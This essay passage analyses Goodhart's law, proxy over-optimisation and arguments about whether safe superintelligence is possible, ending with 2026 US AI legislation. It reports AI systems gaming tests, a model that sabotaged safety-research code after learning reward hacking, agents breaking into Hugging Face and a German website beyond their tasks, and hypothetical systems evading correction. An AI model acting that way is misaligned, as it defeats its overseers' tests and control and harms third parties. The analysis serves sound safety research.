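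Cheating rates haven't moved steadily in one direction. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts on tasks that invited them. In ImpossibleBench, however, more capable models generally cheated more. Dharna and colleagues collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, and concluded in 2026 that large models trained on internet data had not solved the problem and could make it worse. Probably developers are training away known exploits while more capable models are finding exploits that weaker ones would have missed. A falling rate on a fixed set of tests could mean either less cheating or cheating that the tests don't catch.

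The incidents of 2026 had more serious consequences than a faked test result. The break-in at Hugging Face by two OpenAI models, described in the first section, is the clearest example so far of a system pursuing a score far outside its test, although one incident can't establish how general the tendency is. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also reported that a model had behaved harmfully during one of the institute's tests.

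An Anthropic study from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, suggests that learning to cheat on tests can change a system's behaviour elsewhere. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they hadn't trained. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

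Sabotaging that code earned the model no reward, so maximising the training proxy can't explain it. The researchers attribute the sabotage to the model having learned to associate cheating with being a generally untrustworthy system. They tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but the other misbehaviour fell by at least three-quarters. If that misbehaviour depended only on how hard a system optimises its proxy, it would not have fallen, because the proxy and the exploits were the same in both cases. The result supports Turner's view that reward shapes a system's character without becoming its aim, but it also shows that a system can turn against its developers without maximising anything.

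## How the gap between proxy and goal behaves under pressure

People also disagree about how much damage hard optimisation of a flawed proxy does. If it does little, it matters much less whether a trained system is close to being a maximiser. Some think strong optimisation makes a proxy useless, leaving the designers roughly where they started, while others think it makes the proxy ruinous. Most of the mathematical work uses the model from the first section, M = G + ξ, where the proxy score M is the true goal G plus an error ξ. The damage depends on how common very large errors are and whether they tend to occur in harmful outcomes.

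### Light and heavy tails

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. Height has a light tail, since nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. Wealth has a heavy tail, since some people are thousands of times richer than average. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a quantity X heavy-tailed if, for every t above zero,

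e^(tx) × P(X > x)

grows without limit as x increases. This means that the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions have light tails. Power laws, where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to something like 1/x³, have heavy ones.

If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variances, the expected value of G is half the proxy score M. With standard deviations of 1, the top 1% of options by proxy score have an average M of 3.8 and an average G of 1.9. For the top one in a million, the averages are 7.0 and 3.5. G keeps rising with M because extreme values of G or ξ are so rare. A value above 5 is less than a hundredth as common as a value above 4, so the most likely way to reach a total of 8 is to get 4 from each. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between M and G among the top options shrinks to zero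 in this case, but extremely slowly.

With a 1/x³ tail, an error above 5 is about half as common as an error above 4. A very high score then almost always comes from a very large error, and the goal contributes little. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a power-law error. For example, suppose the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³. If we accept only options with a proxy score of at least m, where m ≥ 1.1, the goal's expected value is m/(2m − 1).

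| Options accepted | Lowest proxy score accepted | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.50 |
| Top 8% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 560 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 850,000 | 10 | 0.53 |

Mild selection on the proxy nearly doubles the true value, but extreme selection loses almost all of that gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as strong Goodhart because the proxy (M) and the goal (G) are negatively correlated among the top options. However, the true value only falls back towards 0.5, the value from picking at random.

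The effect of selecting harder depends on how the tails of the goal and the error compare. If the goal's tail is heavier, a very high score usually comes from a very good option, and selecting harder keeps working. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: if the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, it may be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.99, this means selecting no fewer than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is crude, since in the example above the correlation is about 0.96 and the rule would set the limit at the top 30%, but the true value peaks at around the top 8%.

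### Why independent errors can't cause ruin

The return to the starting average is no accident. If the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high proxy score can never push the expected goal below its average in the base distribution, however heavy the tails are:

1. Suppose we accept every option with a proxy score of at least t. An option with true value g passes if its error is at least t − g.
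2. Because the errors are independent of the goal, good and bad options draw their errors from the same distribution. A better option needs a smaller error to pass, so it passes at least as often as a worse one.
3. Selection therefore never favours worse options over better ones, and the average true value of the options that pass is at least the average over all options.

The same reasoning covers best-of-n sampling and any other rule under which a higher score never reduces an option's chance of selection. The result is stronger for the Boltzmann optimiser from the first section, which multiplies each option's probability by e^(kM) = e^(kG) × e^(kξ). If the error is independent of G and its tail is light enough, the second factor has the same finite average at every value of G, so it cancels. Optimising the flawed proxy then improves the goal exactly as much as optimising the goal itself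 with the same k.

Ruin therefore requires either a base distribution that is already ruinous or errors that go together with harm.

Kwa and Thomas discussed the first possibility with readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post that grew into their paper. They call a case "catastrophic" when optimisation ends with no more true value than the base distribution had. One reader objected that this isn't very bad, and that an AI company could take the theorem as proof that the worst case is harmless. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network losing an old skill while learning a new one, but that a superintelligent model's starting point might be more like putting the world irreversibly into a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

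Much therefore depends on what the base distribution contains. The average of the things an office worker might do in an afternoon is perhaps a wasted afternoon, while the average of every outcome a superintelligence could bring about may be a lifeless planet. Marklund and colleagues' specification theorem relies on the second kind of base distribution, so it doesn't require any error to favour harm. The argument is weaker for a system that stays close to a base distribution learned by imitating people.

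### Errors that go with harm

The independence assumption is hard to defend for a powerful system. A reader of the post gave the example of an expert who judges AI alignment proposals. The expert's opinion is normally a good guide to a proposal's quality, but it could be worthless if the proposal contained superhuman manipulation. The manipulation would get the proposal a high score and would probably also make it harmful.

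Suppose one proposal in 10,000 manipulates the expert into giving it a score of 5 when its true value is −5. The expert scores every other proposal correctly, and their values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average true value is 2.6 in both the top 1% and the top 0.1% of proposals by score, but about −5 in the top 0.01%, which consists almost entirely of manipulative proposals. This failure doesn't require heavy tails, since no error is larger than 10, and it occurs even though the correlation between score and true value across all proposals is 0.995.

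The papers that derive harmful or unbounded losses all include some link of this kind. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the link is a shared budget: the robot raises the proxy by taking resources from the features the proxy omits. Cross and colleagues create the link directly by giving the worst state the highest score. Kwa and Thomas acknowledged in the discussion of their post that an unbounded loss would require an assumption about how error and goal depend on each other. They left this assumption out to show that optimisation can fail even without such a link, though they thought the dependent case was more important.

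El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected goal can fall without limit even if the errors look harmless by ordinary measures. In their example, the goal is at most 0 and can be arbitrarily negative, with worse values exponentially rarer. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal falls. The density of large errors shrinks like 1/x⁵ for the best outcomes, and the exponent falls towards 4 as outcomes get worse, so very strong selection favours very bad outcomes.

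The theorem proves that this failure is possible, and it is worrying that checking the average and variance would miss it. But the example is artificial, and the effect requires enormous optimisation pressure. An outcome at −9 is about 8,000 times rarer than an outcome at 0, and its slightly heavier tail makes up for this only when the errors are many thousands of times their usual size. The goal also has to be unbounded below, so the loss can't be infinite if there is a worst possible outcome.

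In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the model to dependent errors. If goal and error are jointly normal, the goal can still rise under selection. The reason is that the expected goal at proxy score m, measured from the averages, is

m × (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M)

If the goal and the error are jointly normal, the expected value of the goal rises with the proxy score m unless their covariance is negative and at least as large in magnitude as the variance of the goal. A jointly normal proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal therefore stays that way, however high the score. In the heavy-tailed example, the goal falls to its minimum of zero because the largest errors are constructed to go with low values of the goal. Dependence between the goal and the error is therefore not enough to cause this collapse, which depends on which outcomes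 have the largest errors.

Dependence between the goal and the error can also make further optimisation useless. Kwa and colleagues consider a goal that follows a standard normal distribution, with a normal error of variance 4 if the goal is between −1 and 1 and no error otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of the goal and perfectly accurate for the best options. If the same error applied everywhere, the expected goal would rise without limit as the proxy score increased. Without error at the extremes, it stops rising because almost every very high score belongs to an ordinary option with a large error. They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because options near the top of the −1 to 1 range need less error to reach a high score than those below them. With either limit, the proxy stops helping but does not become harmful.

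Real proxies often have a maximum score, which by itself makes their error depend on the true value. A coding system that passes every test gets full marks, whether it wrote a working program or edited the tests. Among answers with full marks, the error is largest where the true value is lowest. The result is usually a worthless program, but the trick itself can also do harm, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

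### When a penalty gives no protection

Developers often penalise a language model for moving away from a reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

For example, suppose the reference policy's rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³. A new policy could copy it 99.99% of the time and otherwise produce answers with rewards above a million. This raises the average reward by more than 100, with a KL divergence of about 0.003. By comparison, picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 6. If rewards exceeded x with probability e^(−x) instead, the same increase in average reward would require a divergence of about 100. In the heavy-tailed case, aiming for even larger rewards less often reduces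 the divergence further.

The new policy behaves like the old one almost all the time, so if the true goal has light tails, the goal's average value barely changes. The proxy score rises hugely without a matching improvement in the goal. The χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would guard against this, since it is about ten billion for the same change.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the failure is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed level. A policy can then make its rare exploits more extreme and offset the added divergence by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall back towards the reference. A bounded reward would prevent this failure, but it can introduce a new error. For example, trading profits really are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have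 no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses.

They also prove a more encouraging result. If error and goal are independent and both light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the expected goal rise without limit. They therefore measured the tails of the rewards from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with Starling alone. The rewards mostly looked close to normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens were light-tailed, but its scores for the chat model's text, a more realistic starting point, appeared to be.

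Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so the researchers also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 but would gain only about 0.02 in reward. This is fairly good evidence against the low-divergence exploits described in the theorem, at least for these models. It isn't conclusive, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed.

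These measurements make the over-optimisation curve harder to explain. Light-tailed, independent errors shouldn't cause a downturn, but Gao and colleagues had measured one. Kwa and colleagues think error and goal are most likely dependent, perhaps because answers with large errors have features that people dislike. Alternatively, they suggest, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones, or a better search might find heavy tails in both. Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether the true score falls below that of the untuned model. Heavy-tailed, independent errors can erase the gain, but only dependence can push the score below its starting point.

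### What the measured curves add

The results on model size that Gao and colleagues reported in 2022 still matter because they bear on whether more capable systems over-optimise more, though the exact numbers in the paper are now mainly of historical interest.

Making the proxy larger mostly delayed the downturn. Under reinforcement learning, where the gold score followed d(α − β log d), the same α worked for every size of proxy, and only β fell as the proxy grew. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so raising α/β from 3 to 4 lets the model move about 2.7 times as far before the score turns down. Extra data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which the proxies were hardly better than chance.

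Gao and colleagues compared the effects of optimising models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical to the smaller model's. This counts against the idea that a more capable system always exploits a proxy more. It's weak evidence about superintelligence, though, because it compares only two sizes of fairly weak model.

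A KL penalty did not measurably change the gold score at a given divergence. It only stopped the model sooner, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. They also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh judgements k times during optimisation. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final score rises by βd log k, or about 2.3βd for ten rounds. They didn't test this prediction, and it can't hold for unlimited k, but it supports correcting a proxy during use instead of relying on one fixed version.

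The downturn also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, examines methods that train a language model on preferences directly. GPT-4's judgements stood in for the true score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation.

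Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, described in the first section, means that extra data raises the peak gain very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, increasing that number from 600 to 300,000 would raise the gain by only 40%. The pattern held for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and when random noise reversed a third of the labels. A plain logarithm fitted some of the results about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

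This theory explains why the gain in true reward is limited, but not why it later falls. In the proof, each answer's proxy score is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. The average true reward then always equals the average proxy score, so optimising the proxy harder can't reduce the true reward, and the gain eventually levels off. The falls that other experiments found therefore suggest that trained reward models are badly calibrated for unusual answers, and give high scores where the data justify only average ones. A more cautious proxy could avoid this in principle, as long as its uncertainty was accurate for answers unlike any in its training data.

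### From unknown tails to a limit on optimisation

In a paper from October 2025, Maier and colleagues use the tail theorems to argue for a limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. They begin by pointing out that training never fully achieves even the objective that developers write down. The network can't represent every function, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution. From there, the argument has four steps:

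1. Whether strong optimisation helps or harms depends on the tail of the error compared with the tail of the goal.
2. Nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can know these tails.
3. Avoiding strong Goodhart requires the error to have the thinner tail. This is unlikely for a general-purpose system, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Strong Goodhart is therefore a "plausible default".
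4. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

The second step doesn't imply the third. If we know nothing about the tails, they could as easily be favourable as unfavourable, so the argument depends on the claim about unconstrained dimensions. That claim is doubtful as it stands, because many small, independent errors usually add up to something close to a normal distribution, which has light tails. Heavy tails are more likely when errors multiply or reinforce one another.

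El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a better reason to expect large gaps between the proxy and the goal, which is that a deployed system changes the world it operates in. They simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users come to want whatever it has already shown them, an effect the designers underestimate in testing. Across 100,000 candidate settings, the correlation between test score and true score was 0.8, but the setting with the best test score had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. They say this simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems. It does include a mechanism for the gap, though, which an appeal to unknown tails lacks.

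They also suggest that the error may be heavy-tailed because the goal is. Suppose a proxy gives scores from 0 to 10, while some outcomes are millions of points worse than anything people have seen. The error for such a disaster is enormous whatever score the proxy gives it, so heavy-tailed errors are quite likely for systems that can do great harm. But a system that selects for high scores would not choose a disaster that scores 0, even though the error is in the millions. Once error and goal are dependent, the tails alone no longer determine the result. It depends on how many disasters are among the highest-scoring options, which a general argument about tails can't establish.

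"Strong Goodhart" also covers outcomes that differ greatly in severity. Maier and colleagues describe a regime where further optimisation makes the goal fall, possibly without limit. With independent errors, the goal falls only as far as the base average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang get the unlimited fall from a special construction in which the worst outcomes have the heaviest tails. Maier and colleagues also argue that capable systems would resist correction. That would be a separate route to catastrophe, but the argument relies on the disputed claims about power-seeking from the previous section.

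Their practical recommendation of caution makes sense even if ruin isn't the default, as long as ruin is possible, irreversible and hard to see coming. In the example of the manipulative proposals, the average true value was about the same for the top 1% and the top 0.1%, so a developer watching the trend would have had little warning of the collapse at the top 0.01%. Someone who checked 1,000 random proposals would have had a 90% chance of seeing no manipulative ones.

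The same uncertainty makes it hard to choose the limit. If developers can't locate the breaking point, they can't be sure that a given stopping rule comes before it, and a safety margin doesn't help much without some idea of where that point is. A quantilizer's guarantee avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on the tail of the error. In this example, a 1% quantilizer would pick a manipulative proposal at most one time in 100, but the developer couldn't know that without knowing how common such proposals are to begin with.

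## What must be true for impossibility to follow

Suppose that strong optimisation of a proxy usually does ruin the true goal. Developers could still respond by limiting it, as Maier and colleagues recommend, so the strong impossibility conclusion has to rule out that response and several others. Written out in full, the argument needs at least seven premises:

1. Every objective that designers could give a system differs somewhere from the true goal.
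2. Nobody revises the objective once the system is running.
3. The system chooses whatever leads to the outcomes that score highest on that objective.
4. It is capable enough to bring about extreme outcomes, far from anything in its training or testing.
5. Those outcomes are catastrophic and not merely useless.
6. The harm comes before anyone corrects the system, and nobody can undo it afterwards.
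7. Systems with limited optimisation or a different design would not count as superintelligent, or nobody would build them.

Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all seven together a chance of about 48%. A probability that high would be an excellent reason not to build superintelligence, but it falls far short of proving that nobody could build it safely.

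A more recent critic, Tom Reed, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI research cut off from the real world would not produce a system capable of reaching extremes in most domains.

| Premise | Who denies or doubts it | What remains without it |
|---|---|---|
| Every objective differs from the true goal | Hardly anyone, though Belrose and Pope expect models to absorb human values early | Some objective might be safe however hard a system optimised it |
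| Nobody revises the objective | Russell; Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A warning against objectives that people can't correct |
| The system maximises over outcomes | Turner; Thorstad; Belrose and Pope | Theorems about an ideal agent, which trained systems may or may not resemble |
| It can reach extremes | Reed, for research isolated from the economy | A danger that might lie far off or never arrive |
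| The extremes are catastrophic | Neth and Thorstad, who doubt that the arguments establish it | Wasted effort, or harm of limited size |
| Harm precedes correction and is permanent | Neth in part, who suggests stopping when true value falls | Costly failures that people can learn from |
| No limited or different system would do | Taylor and Heitzig, who design such systems | A case for building something other than a maximiser |

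If a premise of the impossibility argument is false, superintelligence could still be unsafe, because a system can be dangerous without maximising its proxy. For example, an Anthropic model sabotaged safety code without earning any reward for it.

Some premises are also harder to avoid than they look. Kovarik and colleagues point out that repeated correction can itself become a target. If developers keep training a system on human feedback, we can describe it as maximising long-run human approval, which is again a fixed objective. This is a fair warning about manipulation, but the specification theorem still doesn't fully apply, because people can tell the system new things about their preferences after it has encountered its environment.

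*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that whether extreme optimisation of a proxy is catastrophic depends partly on the tails of the proxy's error distribution. It depends even more on whether large errors tend to coincide with harm.

### Three kinds of impossibility

"Impossible" can mean several things here. Safe superintelligence would be *logically* impossible if no design could be both safe and superintelligent. A single design that was both would refute this, even if nobody knew how to find it, so a proof would have to cover every possible design, including systems with exactly the right objective. Kovarik and colleagues' premise about imperfect objectives concerns what designers can *realistically* achieve, so it doesn't establish logical impossibility.

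A weaker claim is that nobody can build safe superintelligence with known methods. This is roughly Yudkowsky's position, and a new method could make it false. Marklund and colleagues' theorem gives the claim some support, at least for methods that fix a consequentialist objective in advance.

Safe superintelligence might also be impossible under competition. Developers would know how to build it, but those who did would lose to rivals who took fewer precautions. Whether this happens depends on laws, prices and what rivals do, so it could change from one decade to the next.

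People often argue for one of these and conclude another. A 2025 paper that claims to establish logical impossibility is an example.

### The Alignment Trap

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) starts from what he calls the Enumeration Paradox. Developers use machine learning because nobody can list all the rules for behaving well in the world. Yao argues that making a learned system safe would take examples covering those rules in every context, and that producing these examples would require the same list that nobody can write. He concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

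The weak step is the one about examples. People can often recognise a bad action without being able to list all bad actions, so they can label cases one at a time. The system must then generalise from those cases to new ones. It may do this badly, but we can only find out by looking at how systems generalise.

Yao then gives five mathematical "pillars". One is a theorem that the safe settings of a neural network's weights have *measure zero*, so randomly chosen weights would have zero probability of being safe. The proof takes a safe network and finds a small change to its weights that reduces its safety margin. This makes the network unsafe if its margin was exactly the required minimum. But if the network had margin to spare, a small enough change leaves it safe, because the margin varies continuously with the weights. All networks close enough to it are then safe too, and together they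 take up a positive volume, so the safe settings do not have measure zero.

A further theorem extends the result to systems that are allowed a small rate of error. Its proof treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, which is backwards. Yao's own experiment also contradicts the theorem's claim that safe policies have measure zero. He sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability under his threshold of 1%, when he should have found none.

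Even if the safe set had measure zero, training could still find it, because training doesn't pick weights at random. For example, gradient descent on x² + y² moves toward the origin from every starting point, although the origin is a single point with no area. Yao's theorem that training almost never reaches the safe set relies on an axiom that almost every training path starting outside the set stays outside, which is very nearly the theorem's conclusion. He defends the axiom by noting that a typical curve misses any set more than one dimension smaller than the space around it. That is true of typical curves, but developers choose training objectives to steer the path somewhere in particular.

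The argument about verification is mathematically more rigorous. Yao shows that checking whether an arbitrary policy is ever unsafe is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as checking that a logical formula is true for every setting of its variables. The proof covers only error thresholds below 2^(−m), where m is the number of input bits, so it applies to ruling out even a single bad input among all 2^m. Yao thinks society will demand an error rate of one in a billion, but for any system with 30 or more input bits, that rate is above 2^(−m) and the proof does not apply. Developers could check such a rate with about three billion random trials, if the trials resembled real use.

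Yao's best point is that good average performance might not show that a system is safe, because a capable system with the wrong goal would search for the rare situations that random tests miss. But this argument assumes that the system is already a misaligned optimiser, which is one of the premises in dispute.

Yao ends the paper with three options: limit capability, accept risks that nobody can fully verify, or invent new approaches to safety. He writes that his results are "not a declaration of impossibility", which is hard to reconcile with his opening pages.

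### The order of the quantifiers

A sound theorem about unlimited optimisation would still leave open how much optimisation is too much. Kovarik and colleagues call their own version of the limit claim *weak* because extinction has to follow only when a system pursues its goal to the extreme. Two claims sound similar here:

- For every mis-specified goal, some amount of optimisation is fatal.
- Some amount of optimisation is fatal for every mis-specified goal.

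Under the first claim, the fatal amount can differ from goal to goal. The Boltzmann optimiser from the first section gives an example. Suppose a proxy scores one disastrous outcome at 1 and everything else at 0, and the disaster has probability p in the base distribution. The disaster becomes more likely than not once the pressure k exceeds

ln((1 − p)/p)

This happens at a pressure of about 13.8 if p is one in a million, and about 230 if p is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Every proxy of this kind has a fatal pressure, but p can be as small as we like, so no single pressure is fatal for all of them.

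If there were only finitely many possible proxies, and extra pressure never made an unsafe proxy safe again, the two claims would be equivalent, because the largest of the fatal pressures would be fatal for every proxy. But that pressure could be enormous, and we could infer little from it about the proxy that designers actually used.

If only the first claim is true, designers may be able to improve the proxy until the fatal amount of optimisation is more than the system will ever apply. If the second is true, then beyond some level of optimisation, no improvement helps unless it makes the objective perfect.

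Neither claim specifies how much optimisation causes harm. That would require what Kovarik and colleagues call a *quantitative* version, which would have to locate at least three points: where further optimisation starts to do damage, where people would have been better off without the system, and where the damage becomes fatal. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues measured, the second point was twice as far out as the first, and there was no third point.

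The gaps between these points determine whether people would get a warning, and whether they could stop, improve the objective and start again. The strong conclusion follows only if the fatal point comes before a system becomes more capable than humans, which no theorem covered so far establishes.

### What a model would have to contain

Kovarik and colleagues also ask what kind of model could test the argument for extinction. They compare the question to a dispute over a rocket pointed straight at the Moon. If a critic says the rocket will miss because the Moon moves, a model with a stationary Moon can't settle the dispute, however accurate it is otherwise.

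By the same reasoning, a model that can test the argument about AI must contain whatever the argument depends on:

- The things people care about can't be basic building blocks of the model. A world with one button marked "help" and another marked "harm" removes the difficulty of specifying either.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle virtually anything. The virtual conference venue Gather Town fails this test, because its many parts are inert.
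- Some outcomes must represent human extinction. Crashing the boat in CoastRunners doesn't qualify.
- The agent needs some way round restrictions. The model could include other agents that react flexibly, let the agent copy itself, make the restrictions part of the world it can tamper with, or contain dynamics that the designers didn't know about.

The model's builders must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. Finally, for a rigorous proof, an outstanding team of experts must be able to find nearly optimal strategies and prove them nearly optimal. The real world meets every condition except the last.

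The theorems in earlier sections fall well short of these conditions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model treats the features people care about as basic quantities, so it fails the first condition. Marklund and colleagues' specification theorem treats outcomes as items with random scores, and includes no objects for an agent to dismantle. These results can still inform parts of the argument, but they don't test the whole of it.

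Each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that met them all might be too complicated to analyse. Running experiments instead might require building the powerful systems that people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction caused by AI may be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

If the danger would be very hard to prove even if it were real, the lack of a proof is poor evidence of safety. But without a proof, nobody can reasonably present the strong conclusion as a mathematical result. Progress may still be possible, because Kovarik and colleagues allow that researchers could split the problem into parts and study each in a manageable model. Experiments on whether coding models tamper with their tests already do this for one part, without risk to humanity.

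### Whether a system would reach the extremes

Many people expect AI to reach extreme capability by automating AI research, with each system building a better successor inside a datacentre. Reed doubts this would work, for the following reasons:

1. AI systems get good at what they practise.
2. AI companies lack the data to let them practise most tasks. There is plenty of text about running a company, but very little of it records the steps involved.
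3. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
4. Simulation doesn't help either. Automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand, and some of the missing information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until people choose it.
5. Most of the data must therefore come from using AI throughout the economy.

An isolated system would keep improving on its own benchmarks while gaining little ability outside them. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. If this happens in coding, where the work is text, we should expect a larger gap in domains where nobody can check the answers from inside a datacentre.

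In Reed's scenario, over-optimisation makes AI less dangerous. The system over-optimises a proxy for *capability*, so it ends up weaker than its scores suggest.

Reed's case rests heavily on the first step, which he infers from the uneven abilities of current models. Later models might generalise better. An isolated system might also develop a very good method of learning, then pick up everything else quickly once it had access to the world. Reed replies that researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a diverse set of real problems to test the methods on. That seems too strong to me as a general rule, because artificial problems could help researchers compare learning methods even if they taught a system nothing about politics or medicine.

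A catastrophe might not need general ability either. A system can practise hacking inside a datacentre, and it is easy to check whether an attack has worked. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested.

Wider use could also make a system capable of much more extreme outcomes without bringing its objective any closer to what people want. Reed treats customers, voters and profits as the measures that count. They do show whether a system can get things done, but a system trained on them would still be optimising proxies for that goal. Reed says he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible, only that it will take slow and expensive work in the real world.

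### Whether harm would come before correction

If Reed is right about the slow work, people would have more chances to notice failures and fix them. Safe superintelligent AI would be impossible only if all those chances came too late.

Recent incidents support part of this. In May 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) cites a September Reuters report that OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks and kept it quiet. Nobody stopped the agents before they acted, and outsiders couldn't respond because they didn't know about the hack. Irwin also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, is harder to monitor than earlier models. But people can repair a website, so the incident isn't evidence that the harm would be permanent.

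The case for permanence is mostly theoretical. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade someone to act for it, build a helper that the order doesn't mention, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody foresaw. A powerful system might get around attempts to correct it in similar ways. If so, a long record of successful corrections would be weak evidence of what would happen with the first system able to resist them. This argument holds only if the system would try to resist, which is the disputed claim about power-seeking.

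Whether failures are permanent also determines how reliable a system has to be. Yao calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second, with an error rate of one in a billion, would fail about every 11.6 days. People could tolerate that if most failures were small and the damage repairable. But if even one failure in a hundred were a permanent catastrophe, the system would be too dangerous to use.

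A small risk of permanent disaster from each generation of AI systems makes disaster inevitable only if the risk stays high enough for long enough. If every generation carried a 1% risk, the chance of disaster over 300 generations would be about 95%. But if the risk started at 1% and people learned enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the total would stay below 2% however long they continued. Nobody knows how quickly the risk would fall.

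### Whether anyone would hold back

A safe design is of little use if nobody adopts it. The competition premise is that nobody would, because a developer who limited optimisation would lose to one who didn't.

Past the peak of the over-optimisation curve, further optimisation makes a system worse at the true goal, and customers who could see this would prefer a system that had been optimised less. Competition still pushes developers past the peak when buyers see only the proxy, or when the harm comes later or falls on somebody else.

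The political record up to mid-2026 mostly supports the premise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares US state bills on advanced AI up to June. The strictest failed to gain support, while more modest bills that matched what companies were already doing became law.

Developers' lobbying gives the competition premise some further support. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and thinks it would arguably make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder than it is now. He thinks Anthropic's business interests influenced the bill. This is one journalist's reading, but if the competition premise is true, we would expect such lobbying even from a company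 that presents itself as unusually cautious.

Some lawmakers want much stronger limits. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. On 19 November, two Democrats and a Republican in the House released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. According to the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, the act would introduce civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", while leaving states free to adopt stronger protections.

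A discussion draft followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates it the strongest of three federal proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

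The main benefit of a cap on growth would be more time to find and correct failures before a more capable system arrived, though it wouldn't improve anyone's proxy. The draft's liability rules address competition more directly. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so they could no longer ignore harm just because their customers don't suffer it.

These proposals may have no effect. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately. American law also doesn't bind every developer. And if Reed is right, limits on automated research would matter less than the sponsors expect, because isolated research wouldn't lead to superintelligence.

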